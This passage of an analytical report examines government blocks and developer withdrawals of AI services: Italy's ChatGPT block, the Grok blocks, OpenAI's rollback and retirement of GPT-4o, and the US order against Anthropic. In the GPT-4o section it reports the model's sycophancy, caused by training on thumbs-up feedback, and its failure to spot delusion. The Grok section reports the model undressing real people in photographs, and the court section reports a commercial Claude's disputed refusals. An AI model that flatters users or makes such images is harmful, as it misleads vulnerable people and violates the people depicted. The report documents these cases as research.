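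Less experienced programmers produced more after the block. Those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later were roughly 10 per cent more likely to record some output in the first two business days, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. The gain then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to detect and fix, though they concede that it may simply have distracted them. Account age is also only a rough measure of experience, since an experienced programmer can open a new account.

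A third analysis, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimates that productivity among its Italian users fell by 8.7 per cent immediately after the block. These studies used different samples and measures, so their results need not agree, but together they offer little support for a large fall in output. The average effect was probably small, and it isn't clear that it was negative.

Programmers in Italy had good alternatives to ChatGPT. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology, kept working there. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard also remained accessible, but Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, who studied Italian share prices, say that Bard did not launch in Europe until July 13.

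Others looked for a way around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to connect from another country. On April 3, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than an estimate based on other EU countries, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Daily figures on VPN use were not available, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also counted users of Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of its harder-to-detect entry points, called bridges, rose by about 9 per cent. Some people evidently did more than search, though nobody knows how many reached ChatGPT. *Beyond Code* reports that VPN searches returned to their earlier level after the block ended.

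The people whose behaviour changed were trying to regain access rather than rushing to leave. Their success would make the measured effects smaller than those of a complete loss of access.

The developer studies provide little evidence about a longer suspension or a newer model. The 2024 paper covers only the four working days before the Easter holiday, so it doesn't measure the effects of a month without ChatGPT. ChatGPT was also just four months old, and programmers mostly used it by typing questions into a chat window and copying out the answers, so they could go back to searching the web. An operator whose product sends a model thousands of requests an hour cannot return to its earlier methods as easily.

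### Share prices and analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared the shares of 228 listed Italian firms with those of 228 firms of similar size and profitability, in the same industries, elsewhere in the EU and in Britain. It classed firms as exposed to ChatGPT if they worked in information or in professional, scientific and technical services, where the technology could help with many tasks. From March 31 to April 28, shares in exposed Italian firms did 8.7 per cent worse than those of their European counterparts, after adjusting for the performance of less exposed firms in each place. Shares in smaller and younger Italian firms also underperformed, by about 7 per cent.

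Part of that gap comes from a gain the Italian firms missed, because exposed firms elsewhere in Europe outperformed less exposed ones by 4.7 per cent over the same weeks. The gap also grew slowly. In a simpler comparison within Italy, exposed firms fell 1.5 per cent behind the rest in the first three days and 5.5 per cent behind by the time ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues think investors took time to work out what the block meant, but unrelated news is also more likely to move prices over a longer period.

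Four weeks without ChatGPT would not have reduced profits enough to explain the fall. A firm valued at 15 times its yearly profit earns about 0.6 per cent of its value in a month, so even losing all of that profit would not justify a drop of 8.7 per cent. Share prices also did not recover notably in the two months after access returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have lost confidence in such firms' long-run prospects because they feared further regulation. If so, the threat of future blocks reduced these firms' value far more than the block itself did.

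That reading is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it. The researchers checked whether exposed Italian firms react more strongly to any bad news about Italy, and found no similar fall in August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook on Italian government debt. They also got similar results when they compared the Italian firms only with British ones, which matters because investors might have expected other EU countries to copy the Italian order. The Italian market as a whole did not react significantly, so investors were not abandoning Italian shares in general. Even so, this was one event in one country, and the largest firms had the most weight in the estimates.

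The evidence on financial analysts is stronger, because the study compares people who follow the same company. During the block, analysts based in Italy were about 11 percentage points less likely to issue a forecast on an Italian firm than analysts based abroad. The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that signs of AI-written text in the Italian analysts' reports became less common and that forecasts became less accurate. The drop in forecasting was larger among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use. It seems that some professionals had come to rely on ChatGPT within a few months and did not replace it immediately. This may be partly because many companies forbid VPNs on their networks.

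None of these studies shows customers leaving OpenAI for a rival. Google may have delayed bringing Bard to Europe because it feared regulators, but the timing alone does not establish that.

### Three governments block Grok

Grok is made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and is available through its own app and website and inside X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women, and sometimes of children, by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. The company and several governments responded over the next few weeks.

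| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | X | Restricted image creation and editing through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers |
| January 10 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| January 11 | Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily |
| January 12 | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened a formal investigation of X |
| January 14 | X | Said that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
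| Mid-January | Philippines | Ordered a block |
| January 21 | Philippines | Announced that access would return |
| January 23 | Malaysia | Restored access |
| February 1 | Indonesia | Restored access on conditions |

X first limited the feature to paying subscribers, which reduced access without making the feature safer. Subscribers could still alter photographs on X, and people could still use Grok's separate app without paying. The British government said the change insulted victims by turning the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

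The company had more warning of the block than its users did, because Malaysia's communications regulator had sent it notices on January 3 and January 8. The regulator found the company's reply inadequate because it relied mainly on users to report abuse, and said access to Grok would stay blocked until X and xAI had effective safeguards.

The terms for Grok's return were looser than the Garante's nine conditions for ChatGPT. The Philippine authorities said xAI had agreed to remove the image-manipulation tools that worried them. The Malaysian authorities said that X had added safety measures and that they would keep watching. Indonesia accepted written commitments from X and warned that it would block Grok again if the company broke them. It is much harder for an outsider to check that a filter catches every request to undress somebody than to check that a website has an age question. Reuters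 journalists who tested Grok after the January 14 announcement could still get it to make sexualised images of real people.

Despite the blocks, people in Indonesia and Malaysia could reportedly still reach Grok with a VPN or through X, which neither government had blocked.

### Whether regulators followed one another

Malaysia blocked Grok one day after Indonesia did. It had already sent two notices by then, so it might well have blocked Grok that week anyway, though the timing looks like imitation. Both governments were reacting to the same images, and both already regularly blocked websites that carry pornography.

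The Philippines is a better candidate. It blocked Grok after X had announced its wider restriction, when the danger should have been falling, and after two neighbours had shown that a government could block Grok without losing X. But it may just have distrusted the company's promise, especially since the first restriction had done so little.

Outside the region, Britain and California opened investigations in the days after Indonesia acted, and the European Commission did so later in January. Italy, which had blocked ChatGPT in 2023, this time issued a warning to users of deepfake tools, naming Grok and ChatGPT among them (Garante Privacy, 2026).

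The reaction to the ChatGPT block had been similar. According to Bertomeu and colleagues, France announced an investigation on April 11, 2023, Spain on April 13 and Germany on April 24, and European data protection authorities set up a joint task force. No other EU country blocked the service. Since then the EU has gained powers over general-purpose models, so a future suspension could cover all member countries at once.

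A first block therefore seems more likely to draw other regulators' attention than to lead them to impose their own blocks. Because a problem in one country can lead to inquiries in five, the developer still has a reason to fix the fault everywhere instead of negotiating country by country.

### Blocking a service or disabling a feature

X also restricted the feature in countries that had not blocked Grok, though one restriction depended on local law. Before the first block, X had limited the feature to paying subscribers worldwide. It also banned all users of Grok's account on X from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing. X said it would stop people generating new images of real people in underwear or bikinis only where such images were illegal, whether or not the country had blocked Grok. The editing ban concerned Grok's account on X, so it left open what Grok's own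 app would allow.

Italy could not have asked OpenAI to fix the problem by turning off a single feature in 2023, because the Garante's main complaint concerned the data used to train the model, and every answer ChatGPT gave depended on that training. With Grok, the harm came from one tool that most of the chatbot's users had nothing to do with. Blocking all of Grok cut them off too, including any operators who used it for ordinary text.

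A government might still choose the broader block because it can impose one through internet providers without the company's help, while only the developer can change which images its model generates. Blocking the whole service puts pressure on the developer to make that change. In all three countries, access returned only after X or xAI had offered something, but by then the company was also under pressure from Britain, California and the EU, so the offers can't be attributed to the blocks alone.

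Disabling a feature does less damage to users than blocking the whole service, and gives them less reason to leave or look for a VPN. It is difficult to enforce, because when X says it has turned off a tool, a regulator has to keep testing Grok on X, in the app and on the website, rewording its prompts each time. Operators are safest if they know in advance which functions a developer can switch off separately. A business that uses Grok to summarise documents would not have noticed if xAI had turned off image editing on the first day, but it could have lost its service when Indonesia blocked Grok entirely.

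## OpenAI's rollback, withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. In August it removed the whole model but returned it to paying customers within a week, and in February 2026 it retired the model from ChatGPT. OpenAI made all three decisions itself, so it could reverse them without anyone's permission. Users lost only a particular version of the chatbot each time, unlike Italians in 2023, who lost ChatGPT altogether.

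### The April 2025 rollback

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behaviour from time to time through extra training, which pushed the model towards answers that scored well on several measures called reward signals. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this signal and several other changes had each looked useful alone but probably combined to weaken the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

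OpenAI's testing missed the new version's sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement) because the company had no test for it. The automated evaluations looked good. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small group of users received the new version while others kept the old one, and the group seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

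OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. It watched the results over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. This reduced the harm quickly without replacing the model. On Monday it started moving everyone back to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. Some users had the flawed version for up to five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at the time at 500 million.

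Users had little warning of the update or of its removal. In its *Model Release Notes* for April 25, OpenAI announced improvements to memory and to scientific and technical problem-solving. It described the changes to the model's manner as "subtle" and said they would make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The update was easy to withdraw because hardly anyone could have come to depend on it in so short a time, and because users had used the replacement version the week before.

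A developer that judges an update by how much people like it may mistake this kind of fault for a success. OpenAI promised that behavioural problems could block future launches, even when A/B tests look good. Other faults are easier to count. In June 2025 OpenAI rolled back a version of o4-mini, a smaller model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

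### The August 2025 removal and return

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) noted the next day, in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, that each account lost the old models as soon as it received the new one. Old conversations reopened in the closest version of GPT-5. OpenAI wanted GPT-5 to choose the right version for each request so that people wouldn't face a confusing menu of models. Developers who used GPT-4o through the API kept it.

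Users protested on Reddit and X, many under the hashtag #keep4o. Altman announced on August 8 that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12 the model was back in the menu for all paying customers. Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from August 6 to 14. About 27 per cent expressed a personal attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 13 per cent described relying on it for work. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so we can infer little from these shares about the 700 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

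The way OpenAI removed the model may have angered people as much as the loss itself. Lai found that posts describing a loss of choice were more likely to mention users' rights, and concluded that taking away the choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest. But both measures come from the wording of the same posts, and someone who already sees the removal as a violation of rights is likely to describe it as forced. Lai accepts that the data show only an association.

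Some of the demand for the old model may also have come from a temporary fault in GPT-5 on the day the protest began. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Altman said that the mechanism for choosing between versions had been broken for much of August 7, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

### The 2026 retirement

GPT-4o's return was incomplete even for paying customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* recounts that in September 2025 OpenAI confirmed ChatGPT could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, whatever model the user had selected. OpenAI had limited one use of GPT-4o without removing the model.

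On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Customers had told the company the previous August that they needed more time to move their work and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI said it had since improved the personality of its newer models and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

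The 0.1 per cent figure probably understates demand among people who could choose GPT-4o. OpenAI had offered the model only to paying customers since August, but it gave the figure as a share of users overall. If, hypothetically, one user in twenty paid, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those with access. That is still a small minority, though it could include the people who would find leaving hardest.

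Fifteen days was also rather short for "plenty of notice". Customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could keep GPT-4o longer, until April 3, inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that a customer has set up for a particular task, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In May 2026 OpenAI gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice of the end of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3.

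OpenAI said in its January announcement that nothing was changing in the API "at this time", but it had told developers in November that it would remove one API version, chatgpt-4o-latest. The removal was set for four days after GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT. This version mattered because it followed the model used in ChatGPT, while the other versions were fixed snapshots identified by date.

| Version of GPT-4o | Notice | Closing date | Length of notice |
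|---|---|---|---|
| In ChatGPT | January 29, 2026 | February 13, 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest (API) | November 18, 2025 | February 17, 2026 | 3 months |
| May 2024 snapshot (API) | April 22, 2026 | October 23, 2026 | 6 months |
| August and November 2024 snapshots (API) | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | 3 months |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster retirement. The last two snapshots received only three months' notice. OpenAI lists the dates but does not explain the shorter notice.

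Developers could thus keep a model called GPT-4o for almost a year longer than ordinary users, but it was not quite the same as the one in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI had said it planned to bring the ChatGPT version's improvements to a dated snapshot. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* reports that it had still not released such a snapshot by August 2026, when the newest one dated from November 2024. An operator could therefore offer its customers something close to the GPT-4o they had used in 2025, but not the same version.

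### Why OpenAI could reverse the stops

OpenAI could undo the April update because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o and ran the servers that handled everyone's requests, so users did not have to install anything. The earlier version also needed no new safety case, since it had been in service until a few days before. The update stayed withdrawn.

Restoring GPT-4o in August was easier still, because OpenAI was already serving the model to developers and could reconnect it to ChatGPT. OpenAI could also leave GPT-5 in place, so people who preferred the new model could keep using it.

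Preserving a model helps customers only if the developer is willing to serve it. In February OpenAI again had both an old version and a replacement, and it was still serving dated snapshots through the API, so it could technically have reversed the removal as it had in August. It chose not to, after giving notice and seeing most usage move to newer models.

### Who said they would leave

Many people threatened to leave in August. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer accused OpenAI of a bait-and-switch and said "I'm done". In a post collected by Lai, a user suggested it might be time to get used to Google's Gemini. Ticong (2025) headlined an article *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*.

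The size of any such loss is unknown. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-4o give no number of cancelled subscriptions, and the two studies of the hashtag count posts, which don't show whether the people who wrote them stopped paying. Upvotes are even weaker evidence, because upvoting takes little effort and doesn't require a subscription. The 0.1 per cent figure doesn't measure cancellations either, since users who switched to GPT-5.2 and users who cancelled would both have stopped choosing GPT-4o.

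The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers can respond to a worsening service by leaving, which he called exit, or by complaining in the hope of improving it, which he called voice. Lai uses this distinction to explain why people protest when a platform has become hard to give up. Most of the evidence from August is of voice. Customers who wanted GPT-4o back also had a reason to stay, because no rival could offer it directly. Willison guessed that there might be a small rush to other companies' chat apps that used GPT-4o through the API, but anyone who switched would have remained an indirect customer of OpenAI.

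Some developers responded to the retirements in the API by saying they would change suppliers. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about the closures announced in April 2026, one developer threatened to move to Mistral, a French company, or to Chinese or open-source models. Another, who was losing a speech model, said they had already found a different provider. One complained that many customers had spent a lot of time fine-tuning older models (training them further on their own data), and the closures applied to those customised versions too. These replies show why a developer might leave after a long notice period, but they are too few to show how many did.

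The GPT-4o case did resemble a run in one way. Altman had said that usage would determine how long the model stayed, and OpenAI later cited low usage when it announced the retirement. Each person who moved to a newer model therefore made retirement a little more likely, which gave the remaining users more reason to prepare to move. But there is no sign that people moved because they expected others to, and anyone who wanted to save GPT-4o had a reason to use it more. OpenAI had made the newer models the default and improved them, which is enough to explain the shift.

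### Whether attachment protects faulty models

If customers become attached to a model, a developer may hesitate to withdraw it even when it has serious faults. During the August protest, Willison pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The company also presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. It still brought GPT-4o back within days and kept it for another six months. Some of the people who fought hardest for the model may have been among those most affected by its fault.

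Some critics saw the protest itself as a sign of danger. A member of OpenAI's technical staff wrote on X in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports the argument that the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. But customers also campaign for software that simply works well for them, and the work-related complaints Lai collected fit that explanation. A developer cannot tell from a protest alone whether a model is manipulating its users or serving them well.

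OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August shows that customers' resistance can keep an older model in service after the developer has decided to replace it. It does not prove that OpenAI put users' attachment to the model ahead of safety. The company had identified weaknesses in GPT-4o but had not declared it too dangerous to offer, and in September it began sending some sensitive conversations to other models. It had also withdrawn the April update quickly, even though test users liked it.

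Notice and a period of overlap can reduce that resistance. OpenAI gave neither in August and reversed its decision the next day. By February customers had had both GPT-4o and its successors for six months, and OpenAI retired GPT-4o despite continued objections. This comparison is weak evidence at best, because the successors had improved and the earlier protest may have worn out some opponents. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement for organisations, which can switch on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt their work.

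These measures work better for a model that a developer wants to replace than for one that it has to stop. If a model had a dangerous fault, six months of overlap would prolong exposure to it. OpenAI therefore reserves the right to retire a model faster for safety reasons, and in such cases promises only as much notice as is reasonably possible.

A developer can withdraw a model more easily if it keeps the weights, because it can restore the model later if the decision proves mistaken. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It acknowledged that retiring a model has downsides for users who value it, but did not promise to keep all its old models available. Storing a model's weights costs little compared with running the model for the public. In August 2025 Altman said that GPT-4.5 was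 restricted to the most expensive individual plan because it used a lot of GPUs, the specialised chips on which AI models run.

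## The order that US agencies stop using Anthropic's models

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every US federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. This was a forced withdrawal, in which an authority orders customers to remove a model from their systems. Other customers kept access to Claude, unlike in that June's shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

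### The dispute over military uses

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov, which had looser terms than the public one. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The bans on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

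In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that could kill by mistake, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

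Pentagon officials objected to a supplier deciding which lawful missions they could carry out. According to WFMD, a Maryland radio station, their spokesman, Sean Parnell, said they did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or to develop weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is true, the two sides were arguing mainly about who should have the final say.

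On February 24 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### The order and the phase-out

Trump posted his order on social media at 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline. He told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but allowed six months for "Agencies like the Department of War" that already used them. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. He also said no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

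A supply-chain designation lets the government exclude a supplier from certain contracts because its products might endanger national security. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found only one publicly reported use of these powers before this dispute. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3 under two laws. Anthropic received notice the next day but did not see the written determination until March 19, according to its opening brief to the appeals court (Anthropic 2026). On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

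Many civilian agencies stopped using Claude sooner. The General Services Administration, which runs a shared AI platform for the government, suspended Claude there on the first day. The personnel office also blocked it that day, and within a week the Treasury no longer had it. Neither Trump nor Hegseth stated a condition for Claude's return. Trump said the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and Hegseth called his decision final.

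### Removing a model from government systems

In a forced withdrawal, the customers rather than the developer have to cut off the model, and an agency may not know everywhere it uses the model. Blocking a chatbot on office computers is easy, but contractors had also built Claude into products they sold to the government, or used Claude to make those products. On March 2, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

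The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause projects it funded that used Anthropic's models.

A replacement then has to pass tests. Before a new Claude model entered service at the Pentagon, officials and cloud companies tried it on prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. A rival's model would presumably need similar checks, and operators may have to rewrite prompts that suited Claude. In October, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still listed the difficulty and cost of switching among the questions for Congress.

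The Pentagon could phase out Claude over six months, despite its dispute with Anthropic, because the copies in its systems did not depend on Anthropic to keep running. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, which undermined one of its main arguments in court.

### Two laws and two rulings

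Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because a separate law governed each designation.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law allows | The Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its national security systems | Agencies can exclude a supplier from contracts and subcontracts |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
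| Early ruling | March 26: temporarily blocked this designation and Trump's order | April 8: left this designation in force |
| Main ruling | August 27: struck down this designation and Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | September 25: upheld this designation by two votes to one |

The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of the company's red lines. He said Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations. Michael later explained that Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception. He also complained that the company had aired the dispute in the press and that one of its executives had questioned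 the use of Claude in an operation.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Section 3252 covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. She noted that the officials' conduct did not fit their stated fears. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the Pentagon, and on March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

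The D.C. Circuit considered a different legal question. According to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that Section 4713 does not require hostile intent, so the judges only had to decide whether Hegseth's view of the risk was reasonable. They thought it was, because Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

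The two courts gave the same incidents very different weight. Lin noted that the refusals involved the commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also confirmed that the company had no objection to the operation. These facts are good evidence against sabotage but less reassuring about reliability, since soldiers cannot wait while a supplier fixes a refusal. However, a commercial model's refusals are poor evidence of how Claude Gov would behave.

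By the time of the rulings, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude Gov after deployment. The appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had answered this point by noting that each update is an entirely new model, which the Pentagon tests before accepting. Tests reduce but cannot eliminate the danger of hidden changes in any company's models, so this danger alone doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

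The government's better argument is that a crucial supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the designation, argued that Lin gave this uncertainty too little weight. It is a strong reason to buy from another supplier but a weaker reason to bar contractors from using Claude, although the Pentagon argued that it could not otherwise manage the risk from subcontractors.

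Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former officials warned that month that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards, since the Pentagon could penalise any safeguard it disliked. The government opposed the rehearing request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

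At the end of the year, the Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors did for it. The civilian side of government had reopened to Anthropic much earlier, when the General Services Administration put the company back on its AI platform and its list of approved suppliers after the March ruling.

### What rivals, employees and consumers did

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed that agreement's safeguards as "safety theater". On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with more companies for the use of AI on classified networks. Axios' *AI+ Government* counted seven companies that day, while the Congressional Research Service lists eight, including Google and xAI.

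The Pentagon already had contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other AI companies, so it had other suppliers. But Anthropic said it had been the first to put frontier models on the government's classified networks. The May agreements came nine weeks after the order, which suggests that the Pentagon did not have a full set of alternatives ready for classified work in February.

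A group of employees from Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it at the D.C. Circuit on March 13, in their personal capacities, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the San Francisco case, 38 people working at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would chill professional debate about AI's risks.

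Consumers seem to have moved towards Anthropic. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store on February 28, the day after the order, and some users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's agreement. App rankings reflect new downloads, so they don't measure how many people switched from ChatGPT to Claude or how many kept using Claude after the news passed.

The financial evidence also suggests that customers did not leave in large numbers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service. Its Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 0.7 per cent of the February figure each year. Anthropic feared much larger indirect losses, and told the San Francisco court that if the restrictions stood, it would lose 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue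 from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Lin gave little weight to the later growth because her injunction had already limited the damage. The growth shows that customers elsewhere kept buying, but not how many contractors left.

### Whether contractors left early

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement prohibited any company that sold to the military from using Claude, even in an office that did no government work. But the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out to contractors on March 2, in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, that neither Trump nor Hegseth had cited a law. Several other law firms suggested that contractors might be wise to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

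The Justice Department later described a much narrower ban in court. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the department said the Section 3252 designation still allowed contractors to use Claude for commercial work and for work for other federal agencies. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. The government also conceded that no law supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity, though he never withdrew it.

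Some contractors had begun to leave before they could know this. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed that defence contractors began assessing their reliance on Claude before the March injunction, and that many sought to end that reliance. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the consequences of working with it. Trade associations for government contractors told the court that contracts had been terminated and partnerships frozen, and that their members had no clear guidance.

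This is good evidence that legal uncertainty drove some customers away, but it does not show how many. Customers who made anxious enquiries did not necessarily cancel, and both Anthropic and the trade associations had reason to stress the harm. Early news reports described some defence contractors who stopped using Anthropic's models and others who waited to see how the dispute ended. The partner that switched may also have had little choice, since Trump's order covered the Food and Drug Administration even though Hegseth's designation did not.

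These departures also lack an essential feature of a rush to exit, that each departure gives others more reason to leave. Contractors feared losing Pentagon business, and that risk did not obviously grow when another contractor dropped Claude. A large contractor that stopped using Claude might have required its subcontractors to stop too, but they would then have left because of their contracts, not because they feared being last. Some companies may also have worried about standing out once their competitors had left, but there is no direct evidence of this.

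Parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models or sought new ones. The Pentagon used them to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By April, the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model that can find weaknesses in software, according to news reports. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. Lin's injunction had suspended Trump's order by then, so these agencies were not necessarily defying it.

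The Pentagon had hardened its position by November. Michael told CNBC on November 20 that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. His answer did not rule out other uses, and in May he had described Mythos as a separate national security matter for the whole government.

The Pentagon could keep using Claude for up to six months, but its contractors faced an immediate ban of uncertain scope and could lose their largest customer if they misread it. A contractor that could replace Claude cheaply had good reason to stop using it at once, even if the ban probably did not apply. If the government had published the Justice Department's narrower reading on February 27, many of these companies would have had much less reason to hurry.

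## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, less than four months after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, his administration ordered Anthropic to keep two new models from foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Its other models kept running, so customers lost the most capable version of Claude but not their supplier. They had no warning, so they could leave only during the suspension, or afterwards because they feared another.

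### From release to return

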